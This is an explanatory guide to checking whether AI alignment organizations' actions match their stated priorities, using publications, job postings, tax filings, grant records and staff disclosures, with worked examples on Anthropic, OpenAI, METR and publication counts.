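# Auditing alignment organizations through publications, job postings and financial filings

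## What outsiders can check, and from which records

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Nonprofits, university groups and teams inside AI companies work on it, and most of them publish some account of their goals and how they plan to reach them. An outsider can compare that account with an organization's published papers, job postings and public tax filings, the grants that funders report, and whatever the organization discloses about its staff and computing power. This audit requires no permission or inside contact. Others can repeat it from the same documents, and an organization that disputes the result can point to a document the auditor missed.

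### Alignment organizations and stated priorities

An alignment organization is a nonprofit, company or team whose stated purpose includes making AI systems act as intended or preventing catastrophic harm from them. A company that sells AI models counts if it also claims to make them safe, even if critics dispute that claim.

The word "includes" covers many organizations that also do other work. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by a contractor who tried to map the whole field for the training programme MATS Research, gives two examples. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity, supports work on many threats to humanity's survival besides AI. Non-Trivial, an online incubator for young researchers, also covers biosecurity, climate and global health, and an estimated 10 to 25 percent of its funding and effort goes to AI risk. Counting either organization's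 full budget as alignment spending would overstate the size of the field, and excluding both would understate it, so an auditor has to say which part of an organization a figure covers.

A stated priority is something an organization says, in a dated public text, that it will put first, spend on or refrain from. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei promised continued investment in safety research. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he also said that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as safety required. Nonprofits make such commitments too, and some are easier to check. FAR.AI, a US research nonprofit, caps its revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10 percent of its yearly total.

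The definition includes the date because plans change. A nonprofit that openly dropped a research programme in 2023 does not break a promise by hiring for other work in 2025.

### Who relies on these statements

A donor choosing between two research groups, or a graduate deciding where to work, usually starts from a strategy page that the organization wrote about itself. Journalists use the same pages to explain which organization does what. A legislator who takes advice from a self-described safety organization has reason to ask whether safety is most of what it does. All of them are reading text by people who also want to raise money and recruit. Even a sincere strategy page can mislead, because plans go out of date when a team leaves or a large grant arrives for a specific purpose.

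The best-known outside reviews of AI safety organizations for donors were a yearly series by a writer who signs as Larks. They appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their giving and careers to do as much good as possible. Larks read each organization's papers from the past year, weighed them against its budget, and compared its reserves with its planned spending to judge how urgently it needed money.

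Larks stopped writing the reviews after six years because the work took too long, conflicts of interest had accumulated, and large funders had changed the small donor's position. Larks argued that if large funders already support an organization, a small gift mostly lets them give less. If they have considered it and declined, a small donor who disagrees is probably wrong, and if they have never heard of it, a reviewer probably could not help either. One reader replied that the large funders were now the audience and might change their minds after reading the review. That reply has some force, and Larks's argument concerns only where to give. It does little for applicants or reporters, who cannot leave the question to a grantmaker.

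Other surveys cover similar ground. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* describes the aims, methods and approximate staff numbers of alignment groups, and lists Larks's reviews among its predecessors. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* estimates funding and full-time staff, though its writers say that, unlike Larks, they are not mainly trying to direct donations. The MATS mapping of spring 2026 set out to find or estimate the headcount and annual spending of every organization in the field, almost entirely from public information. These surveys describe organizations or help readers choose among them, but much of the same material can be used to check whether an organization's actions match its statements.

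### Financial audits and judgements of research quality

An audit is ordinarily an examination of accounts. In many countries, the rules for audits follow *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants. Under that standard, a financial auditor gives an opinion on whether an entity has prepared its financial statements, in all material respects, according to the applicable accounting framework. The entity's managers must give the auditor all the relevant information they know of, anything further the auditor requests for the audit, and unrestricted access to the people whose evidence the auditor needs. With that access, the auditor aims for "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the statements are free from material misstatement, whether due to fraud or error.

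An outsider working from public records has none of these powers and cannot reach that level of confidence. The two audits also have different purposes. IFAC states that the auditor's opinion does not assure that management has run the entity efficiently or effectively. Suppose a charity promises to spend mainly on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and then spends most of its money on conferences. If the books record the conferences correctly, an accountant can sign them without reservation. A clean opinion means that the accounts give a fair picture of the charity's finances, but the donor still has to find out whether the charity kept its promise.

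A strategy audit can borrow two ideas from accounting. A misstatement is material when it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. By the same threshold, releasing nine papers after promising ten is immaterial, because it gives nobody a reason to act differently. According to the standard, most of an auditor's evidence is also persuasive rather than conclusive, even with access to internal records. Evidence from outside is weaker still, so findings based on it should be worded more cautiously.

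Judging the quality of research is a separate and harder job. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* points out that the conclusions of such a review depend on what makes alignment research valuable. Its writer thinks that depth matters most at present and is very difficult to produce or assess. An audit of stated priorities can leave that question open. It may find that one group spent every dollar as promised on research that leads nowhere, or that another abandoned its plan and did better work as a result.

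### Five families of records

A record is any public document or dataset that an auditor reads. The commonly used records fall into five types, each of which measures something different.

| Record family | What it measures | Usual delay | Legal forms it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Output: work that the organization finished and chose to release | Weeks to a year or more after the work | All forms, though an organization may release little or nothing |
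| Job advertisements | Intention: work that the organization plans to staff | Days, but the advertisement may vanish once someone takes the job | Any organization that recruits openly |
| Tax filings and accounts | Spending, by legal body and accounting year | US nonprofits: about 4½ to 10½ months after the year ends. UK private companies: up to 9 months | US tax-exempt organizations, UK limited companies, companies with listed shares |
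| Grant databases | Funding: awards that a funder chose to list | Weeks to months after the award, depending on the funder | Any recipient of a listed grant, including university groups and sponsored projects; not investment or sales |
| Headcount and compute disclosures | Capacity: people and computing power | No common schedule: staff pages change at any time, filings appear yearly or quarterly | All forms, mostly by choice; listed companies disclose more |

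How late each record appears matters as much as what it contains. After an organization announces a new priority, job postings may appear within weeks and the first papers within a year, but financial filings take much longer. The main financial record for US nonprofits is Form 990, the annual public information return that most larger tax-exempt organizations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* gives the deadline as the 15th day of the fifth month after the accounting year ends, with an automatic six-month extension available. For a nonprofit that uses the calendar year, the deadline is 15 May, or mid-November with the extension. Its spending in January 2025 may therefore not become public until November 2026, some 22 months later.

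British deadlines produce a similar lag. According to the UK government's guidance, *Accounts and tax returns for private limited companies*, a private company has nine months after its financial year ends to file its accounts, and a new company has 21 months from registration to file its first. A young organization can therefore recruit a team and publish several papers before there are any accounts to compare them with.

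An auditor assessing an organization's current work has to rely on job postings and papers, and can check them against spending only later, when the financial filings appear. The different types of record may conflict only because they cover different periods. For example, a nonprofit that moved from technical research to policy work in early 2026 could be advertising policy jobs that autumn while its most recent public return still described a year of technical research.

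### How legal form shapes the trail

The last column of the table shows why one group can be much easier to study than another of the same size that does the same work.

US nonprofits usually disclose the most about their finances. They must let the public inspect each annual return, including schedules and attachments, for three years, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*. Anyone who asks in person should normally get a copy immediately, and the organization must answer a written request within 30 days, unless it has already posted the return online. The IRS must also provide these documents on request, but may take up to 60 days. The application for tax exemption is public too, according to a companion IRS page, and can include an early account of what the founders intended to do.

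The main gap in the filings is donors' identities. Exempt organizations other than private foundations need not disclose contributors' names, so a return can show how much money arrived without showing who gave it. Grant databases identify some of these donors by listing the grants that funders made. Very small groups disclose even less. NSTP's *Due Date Coming Up for Calendar Year Tax-Exempt Organizations*, a notice for tax professionals, explains that organizations with gross receipts of normally $50,000 or less can generally meet the annual filing requirement with Form 990-N, a short form with no breakdown of spending.

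Companies House (2021), the UK's registrar of companies, requires every limited company to file accounts each year, even if it is dormant. Kreston Reeves' *Companies House accounts filing changes from April 2028 explained* notes that many smaller businesses can currently file reduced information without detailed trading results. A reader of such a filing may learn what an alignment company owns and owes but almost nothing about what it did during the year. A reform due in April 2028 will require small companies to file a profit and loss account, but Companies House announced in June 2026 that they may opt out of publishing it. The registrar, the police and the tax authority will still see the figures if a company opts out.

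A university group normally has no legal existence of its own. The university files the accounts, and their totals don't separately show the spending of a group of a dozen researchers. Outsiders can check papers that carry the group's name, advertisements on the university's job site, and grants that funders list. Some of the group's costs may appear in another organization's accounts. BERI, for instance, manages research support expenses for 26 participating research groups, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, so a search for one group's spending can lead to that charity's filings.

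A fiscally sponsored project may have a website, a staff and a budget in the millions but no tax return under its own name. Its fiscal sponsor is a charity that legally houses it, so the project's money appears in the sponsor's filings. FAR.AI's money, for example, appeared in the filings of Players Philanthropy Fund, which housed it for most of 2022. An auditor who finds no return should look for a sponsor before suspecting concealment.

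Private AI companies can leave outsiders the fewest records to check. A private company in the United States generally does not have to publish accounts, and nothing obliges it to publish research. Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, is an extreme case. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* reports that it raised $3 billion in two years and has an estimated 50 staff, but has made public only a 217-word manifesto and a link for applicants. An outsider therefore has almost nothing with which to test the company's claims, although the scarcity of papers does not show that it does no safety work.

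Selling shares to the public changes this abruptly. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US market regulator, but its accounts stayed private until it filed the 335-page public version in late October. Drawing on that filing, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) put the company's computing bill at $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same months in 2025.

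Anthropic defines its own cost categories. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) describes three main cost lines: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. According to the article, Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split of computing power between training, research and serving. The research line combines the training of new models with other research and internal use, so outsiders cannot tell from the three lines what fraction of the computing power goes to safety work.

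When an organization changes its legal form, the records available to outsiders can change too. Ought began as a US nonprofit doing alignment research. In September 2023 it spun off Elicit, a research tool, as a separate for-profit company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* raises the question of how donors might feel about a business built on research they had paid for. In a comment on the same page, Austin Chen used Ought's Form 990 filings to estimate that it had spent about $10 million over its life as a nonprofit, and argued that the sale of its Elicit shares had brought back some $8 million for charitable use. Nonprofits' Form 990 filings are public, but Elicit, as a private company, files none, so outsiders cannot estimate its spending the same way.

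## Turning a stated strategy into claims that records can contradict

A strategy page usually mixes plans, values and predictions, and no tax return or job page could contradict most of its sentences. An auditor first has to work out which sentences make a claim that could turn out wrong. To do this, the auditor saves a dated copy of the statement and splits it into single claims. For each claim, the auditor names a record to check, the period it should cover and a result that would contradict the claim, then writes down innocent explanations for that result. The auditor settles all of this before looking at the data.

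### From a strategy page to a list of tests

Organizations edit their websites, often without notice, so an auditor needs dated copies. For example, METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, states on a donation page captured on 25 August 2026 that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In *Quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described a looser rule, under which METR was open to such donations as long as they excluded senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. Without the dates of both statements, a reader cannot tell whether METR tightened or relaxed its rule, or which rule applied to a particular gift.

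Auditors can often recover old versions of an organization's public statements. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) follows one contract term through seven years of OpenAI's announcements. The term would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In February 2026 the two companies said that their arrangements for AGI were unchanged, but by late April the term appeared to be gone. Willison also checked the wording of OpenAI's charter using a capture from archive.org, a public archive of old web pages. A capture proves only that the text was online that day, so the auditor should note the capture date as well as any date on the page.

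The next step is to split the text into separate claims. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original wording. They split one sentence about empowering safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children into four questions, because a company could do one of those things and neglect the rest.

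A nonprofit's strategy can be split into claims the same way. The founders of a new research organization wrote in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that they would pursue a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets and were "investing heavily in automation" to speed up the work. That gives at least three claims. Papers can show whether the organization does both theory and experiments. The automation claim needs a threshold, because "heavily" has no agreed meaning. An auditor might count it as evidence against the claim if fewer than one in five technical job ads mention automation, and should state that the threshold is the auditor's own.

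Each claim then needs a result that could count against it. Some of the White House indicators lacked one for certain companies. On watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, 14 of the 16 companies got full marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many of them did so because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. An auditor would do better to mark such a claim "not applicable" than to count it as a promise kept.

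Before checking the records, the auditor also lists ordinary reasons they might seem to contradict a true claim. If an organization announces a new team but advertises no jobs for it, existing staff may have moved across, or the money may have arrived late. The auditor can check some of these explanations against other public information. If staff moved across, for instance, the staff page should soon list existing employees under new titles.

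The auditor has to settle all of this in advance because it is easy to find a reason afterwards why an awkward result doesn't count, or why an innocent one does. Wang and colleagues did not fully fix their criteria beforehand. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. The whole team discussed the rest and sharpened the criteria as disagreements came up. With commitments this vague, some revision was probably unavoidable, and they published a justification for every score. But auditors who change criteria while looking at the evidence can end up fitting the criteria to it. It is safer to test and revise the criteria on a different organization, then post a dated copy before starting the real audit. If a criterion still has to change, the auditor can report the result under both versions.

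### Five types of statement

A stated strategy may rank one aim or activity above others. On its about page, captured on 9 February 2026, METR calls the accuracy and impartiality of its company assessments "our highest priority". An auditor can hardly test that claim with public records, because no filing measures impartiality. A ranking of activities is easier to check against job advertisements, papers and spending, if the auditor defines "first". A director may give policy work the most attention even though it costs less than research that needs expensive computing.

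An organization can also rank a cause first without changing how much it works on it. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced a new direction for the careers-advice nonprofit, but added that many of its staff already considered AI risk its most important priority. If it published only slightly more articles on AI after the announcement, that would be poor evidence against the new ranking, since most of its articles may already have been about AI.

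Numerical targets are the easiest to test. Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported three people in its San Francisco office and a goal of "growing to 10+ by the end of the year". A staff list that gives locations could show in January 2027 whether the office reached ten. Apollo also offers transfers between offices, so the San Francisco office could reach ten without the organization growing by seven. Because the figure is a goal, a count of eight would be a missed target rather than a broken promise.

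OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a global fund for independent research, and outsiders could use the fund's grant records to help check whether the money arrived. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its secured computing power to alignment was just as precise, but outsiders couldn't check it because they had no record of the total or of the share that went to alignment.

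Mission statements are among the hardest claims to test against records. The Alignment Research Center, a US nonprofit, gives its mission as "to align future machine learning systems with human interests" (in a copy of 5 June 2026). No public record can contradict this, because almost any research programme could sincerely serve it. In the next sentence on the page, the center describes its current work as theoretical research on formal explanations of how neural networks behave. That is much more useful to an auditor, because it would be undermined if the center's papers over the following two years were mostly about policy. An auditor can still track changes in a mission's wording. Gioino (2026) counted six changes to OpenAI's in nine years, in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

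A promise to abstain is a commitment not to do something, such as research that makes AI systems more capable. One clear violation breaks the promise, but no number of records without a violation can fully confirm it. On a page captured on 29 May 2026, METR says of its risk assessments that it "does not accept compensation for this work", though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. Tax filings can partly test this claim. A filing that showed a payment from an AI company for an assessment would contradict it, but one that reported only total fee income would not, since the fees could come from other work.

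An unwritten promise is much harder to audit. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post about Anthropic's safety rules, one critic describes what he took to be a promise by Anthropic not to advance the state of AI capabilities. He says many employees disputed that the company had broken it, and he contrasts it with the company's explicit written policy. Without a dated text, an auditor can report the dispute but has no wording to check against the records.

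An exit condition is a circumstance in which an organization says it would stop or change course. The best-known example is in OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Auditors can't test this commitment against public records until the trigger occurs, and even then somebody has to decide whether the rival is value-aligned and how likely it is to succeed.

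More precise triggers may not solve the problem. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 tied stricter safeguards to defined levels of AI capability. Anthropic (2026) reported in its February revision that these levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that it was sometimes unsure whether a model had passed one. If the company could not tell from its own test results, an outsider has little chance of telling from published summaries. Outsiders can check whether the trigger is still in the current text, and whether the organization publishes the measurements it depends on.

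### How much one record should change the verdict

A contrary result rarely settles a claim by itself. How much it should count depends on how often the same result would turn up if the claim were true, compared with how often it would if the claim were false. Statisticians call this comparison the likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = P(record if the claim is true) / P(record if the claim is false)

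P stands for probability. The auditor multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, because the record is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

Suppose a small organization announces that policy is its first priority, then advertises no policy jobs over the next year. The auditor counts the claim as false if the organization gives more staff time to research than to policy. If the claim is true, the auditor puts the chance of seeing no policy advertisements at 0.3, because a small group may already have its policy staff or recruit through contacts. If the claim is false, the auditor puts the chance at only 0.6, because an organization that mostly does research may still hire a policy officer. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so even odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 2, and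 the probability that the claim is true falls from 50 to about 33 percent. The lack of advertisements is weak evidence, since an auditor who began with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the claim would still be at 2 to 1 in favour.

Using the same figures, if the organization had advertised a policy job, the ratio would have been 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75. That would have raised a probability of 50 percent to about 64 percent, so neither result is strong evidence.

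A lack of policy ads is stronger evidence when an organization hires more people. Suppose one with the same stated priority fills 40 posts in a year and advertises no policy posts. Referrals and internal moves could hardly explain that, so the auditor might put the probability of seeing no policy ads at 0.02 if the priority is real and 0.4 if it isn't. The ratio is then 0.05, which turns even odds that the priority is real into odds of 1 to 20.

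The probabilities are judgements, and somebody who dislikes a result can argue for different ones, which is another reason to write them down early. In the first example, raising 0.3 to 0.5 would bring the ratio up to 0.83, and the missing advertisements would hardly matter. The list of innocent explanations helps in choosing the top number of the ratio, because each plausible explanation raises it.

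Likelihood ratios also help in interpreting other people's scores. Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 on an indicator when they found no public document that satisfied it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored 0 on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that someone would have to steal to copy a model. But a company with excellent security may well keep quiet about it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Silence is therefore likely whether or not the company keeps this commitment, and the ratio is probably close to 1. Silence about a promised public report is much stronger evidence of a broken commitment, because the company can only keep that promise by publishing the report.

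### Matching the test period to the record

Because job advertisements, papers and tax returns lag behind a new strategy by different amounts, each needs its own test period. An auditor who looks too early will be testing the old strategy. The lags for hiring and papers vary a lot between organizations, and tax returns usually come last. OpenAI's return for 2024, for example, came out in November 2025, according to Ebrahim, in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*. For a US nonprofit that announced a new strategy in January 2025 and uses the calendar year, a reasonable set of test periods would be:

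| Record | When to look | What an earlier check may pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | April to December 2025 | Vacancies left over from the old plan |
| Papers | January 2026 onwards | Projects that began before the announcement |
| Form 990 for 2025 | May to November 2026, when it appears | The 2024 return, which covers spending before the change |

The end of the period a claim covers matters too. In December 2024, Apollo Research said in its *18-month update* (2024) that in 2025 it would increase its work on evaluations of scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend), safety cases, and pre-release tests of frontier models. By May 2026 its agenda had moved from scheming evaluations to what it calls the "Science of Scheming", the study of whether and how such behaviour arises. A fall in new evaluation projects during 2026 would not contradict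 the earlier plan, which covered 2025. An evaluation paper that appeared in June 2026 might report work done under that plan.

Organizations sometimes change their work before they announce the change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, for example, announced a pivot that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made "over the past year". An auditor who compared the team's papers from just before and just after that post might find almost no difference and wrongly conclude that the team had not changed its work. In such cases, the comparison has to start from before the change began.

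### Broken commitments and changes of mind

Once the dates are in order, the auditor can tell whether an organization broke a commitment or openly changed its mind, which critics often confuse. It broke the commitment if it acted against a text that was still in force, and it changed its mind openly if it first withdrew or replaced the text, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did in its 2024 strategy. Even if the new direction is worse, the auditor has to test later records against the new text.

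Anthropic's revision of 24 February 2026 is a hard case. The old policy linked higher capability levels to required safeguards, and many readers understood it as a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The new one separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the industry, and describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments". The company announced the change and gave reasons, including slow government action and requirements it might be unable to meet alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes a further justification, that burdensome requirements gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

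Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always allowed for changes, including the removal of key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the comments, one critic said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treated the revision as abandoning earlier commitments and asked how far Anthropic had broken promises.

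On the written record, this was an announced change. The critics still have a point, because people can't rely much on a commitment that its maker can withdraw at any time. Auditors should therefore copy any revision clause next to the claim at the start of the audit, and treat a freely revisable commitment as a statement of current policy. They should then report that Anthropic withdrew a commitment. Calling that a breach would require evidence that it acted against the old text before 24 February, or a dated assurance that it would not change the text.

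In the new policy, Anthropic also pledges to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outsiders can check whether it does. It released the first report with the policy, so the second was due by late August 2026.

Organizations can also leave a commitment out of a new document without withdrawing it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, sets out new operating principles for OpenAI. It describes expected periods of collaboration with other AGI projects but does not repeat the charter's commitment to stop competing with a rival and assist it. The charter was still online, with that clause, when it was copied on 16 August. An auditor needs both texts, because the April one alone might suggest that OpenAI had dropped the commitment, and the charter alone would not show the possible shift. The auditor can fairly report that OpenAI has published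 two texts and has not said in either which one governs. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Anyone who keeps dated copies of both pages can test that promise. OpenAI will have broken it if the clause disappears from the charter without a public explanation.

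## Counting publications

Papers are usually the most direct record of what a research group's staff worked on, so counting them by topic is a natural way to check whether the group's work matches its stated priorities. People often summarize the result as a safety share, the fraction of a count that they class as safety work. The count can be of papers, job advertisements, staff or dollars, and a safety share means little unless readers know which.

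Anyone counting safety publications has to decide which outlets to search, what counts as safety, who or what classifies the papers, how to credit a paper by several organizations, and whether to weight all papers equally. Four counts published between 2024 and 2026 made these choices differently, and their results differ so much that they seem to describe different fields.

### Which outlets to search

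The largest of the four covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. Its compilers classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety papers. The yearly share rose about 25-fold.

| Year | Safety share of accepted papers | Safety papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
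| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Conference proceedings are a convenient source for counting publications. Anyone can obtain the same list of papers, and each one passed reviewers who rejected at least 70 percent of submissions. But alignment researchers publish much of their work as reports, preprints, workshop papers and forum posts, which the proceedings leave out. Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers concern agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and choose. Nine concern AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it has harmful aims. If a nonprofit that works on agent foundations has no conference papers in a given year, an auditor can infer almost nothing about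 whether it kept to its plan.

Company websites have different gaps. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 items from Google DeepMind's index of papers, which starts in 2023. A language model judged from each title whether the item was about safety, and Finke fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. Finke found that OpenAI's share was rising, DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, and Anthropic's was on a "very robust downwards trend". Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

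That conclusion is shaky, because Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the count missed. A reader listed about 15 of them, including work on lie detection and on whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Finke replied that a second version would have to include the blog. Including it could change the result a lot. If Anthropic's main site carried 30 posts in a year and 12 were about safety, the safety share would be 40 percent. Adding 15 safety posts from the blog would raise it to 27 out of 45, or 60 percent. If a company moves its safety posts to a new site over several years, a count of the old site will show a decline even if the research has not changed.

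Finke offered another explanation, that the people behind products such as Claude Code had become more vocal. The confidence intervals around the three companies' curves also overlap or nearly overlap. Anthropic's share may still have fallen, but a count of 86 posts from one of its sites is weak evidence that it did.

The companies' sites also differ in what they publish. A paper listed in an index is less significant than a post on a company's front page, and Finke thought that OpenAI set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic did. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini language models. Those papers lower the safety share of its publications, but they are not evidence of how it divides its effort on language models.

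Searching several sources reduces such gaps but does not close them. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams reviewed safety papers by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They read through the companies' websites and searched the preprint site arXiv for titles containing terms related to safety, and ended up with 80 papers. In September 2024 they corrected an error in their code that had excluded some papers from an earlier version. Even after the correction, an interpretability specialist estimated that the dataset missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability research. Most of the missing papers he listed had no matching keyword in the title and no link from the company's site. The team decided not to add them because correcting the data for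 only one company would have made the three harder to compare.

Large databases can omit an organization entirely. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six US universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Their main source, an open database of research papers called OpenAlex, had no papers from Anthropic. They added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, and they warn that their sample probably understates corporate research.

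Following citations is also biased, because it usually misses work that nobody cites in the usual academic form. The maker of one recent database started with about 350 safety papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read the roughly 3,000 that looked most relevant. The database at first missed two papers from a well-known series of interpretability articles that researchers publish as web pages.

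For a single organization, the auditor can usually build a better list by hand, starting with the group's publications page and adding every blog it runs, its staff's own publication pages and the forums where they post. The auditor then merges different versions of the same work, so that a preprint, a conference paper and a blog summary count once. A sensible test before using the list is to take ten of the group's works from another source, such as a funder's report or a rival's bibliography, and check how many it includes. If three are missing, the list is probably missing many more. Even a complete list contains only what the organization chose to release, which can raise or lower its safety share.

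### What to call safety

The definition of safety research can change a count as much as the choice of outlets. Delaney and colleagues counted technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They left out policy research and ways to fix a system after its release. Strauss and colleagues counted "safety and reliability" research over a product's whole life, including bias, privacy and governance. The conference count had one category for fairness and another for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI, and included neither in safety. Strauss and colleagues would therefore count a study of racial bias in a hiring tool as safety research, while the conference count would list it under fairness.

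Some of the boundaries between safety and other topics are very fine. Interpretability is the largest safety topic in the conference count, with 657 papers, but explainable AI falls outside safety. Researchers in both fields try to explain why a model produced a particular output, and they often choose between the two terms according to which community they belong to.

Safety work is even harder to separate from capabilities work, which is research meant to make AI systems more able. The largest category in the review by Delaney and colleagues was better use of human feedback in training, with 31 of the 80 papers. Interpretability had 19, robustness had ten, and tests for dangerous capabilities had nine. No other category had more than three, and control had none. Researchers first developed training on human feedback for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell.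 Someone who regards that work as product development would remove up to 31 papers, leaving as few as 49. Delaney and colleagues say that no clear boundary exists and that some work belongs on both sides.

The best protection against arguments of this kind is a codebook, a written definition with rules for hard cases. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, has published a good example. It defines safety research as research focused on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. The definition comes with rules such as these:

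- Safety must be the main subject of the article, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper is not enough.
- General improvements in accuracy or efficiency do not count, even if they make a system more robust indirectly.
- Bias, explainability and alignment with human values ordinarily count, but most privacy-preserving machine learning doesn't.
- If the subject of an article is unclear, the reader should assume that it does not qualify.

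Staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried the definition on real articles and revised it several times before anyone trained a classifier on their labels. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used that definition to estimate that about 45,000 safety-related articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research. The conference count gives 1.5 percent for 2023. The two figures are close partly by luck, since ETO applied a much broader definition to a much larger and more varied body of research.

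Even a careful codebook can be a poor fit for a particular audit. ETO excludes research agendas, and articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later research are less likely to qualify. Theoretical alignment groups write a lot of both. Under these rules, a nonprofit that spent a year working out what it means for an AI system to accept correction could have a very low safety share even if it did no capabilities work.

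Nearly everything that most alignment nonprofits publish is about safety, so the safety share isn't the most useful number for them. These groups usually say they give priority to one kind of safety work over another, so the codebook has to separate those kinds. If a group says that interpretability comes first, the auditor should define interpretability from the group's own description of its programme and compare the number of papers on that topic with the number on everything else. If the definition is disputable, counting under both a narrow and a broad version will show whether the choice changes the result.

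### Who or what sorts the papers

People can sort 80 papers in a few days. Delaney and colleagues read each title and abstract, put papers that touched on several topics in the best-fitting category, and changed some of their choices after a language model checked them. Sorting 55,794 papers that way would take years, so the conference count used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap language model, to sort them by title and abstract. The instructions to the model and its reasoning for each paper were published, so readers can check any label they doubt.

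Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned terms such as "language model" or "transformer", and filtered them in two stages. They first kept the papers with at least one word from a list that included "alignment", "bias", "evaluation" and "risk", which removed roughly half. A language model then rejected most of the rest, leaving 1,178. This second stage can remove irrelevant papers that passed the first because "evaluation" turns up in almost any machine-learning abstract. However, a relevant paper dropped by the keyword stage is lost, such as one on deceptive models whose abstract used none of the listed words.

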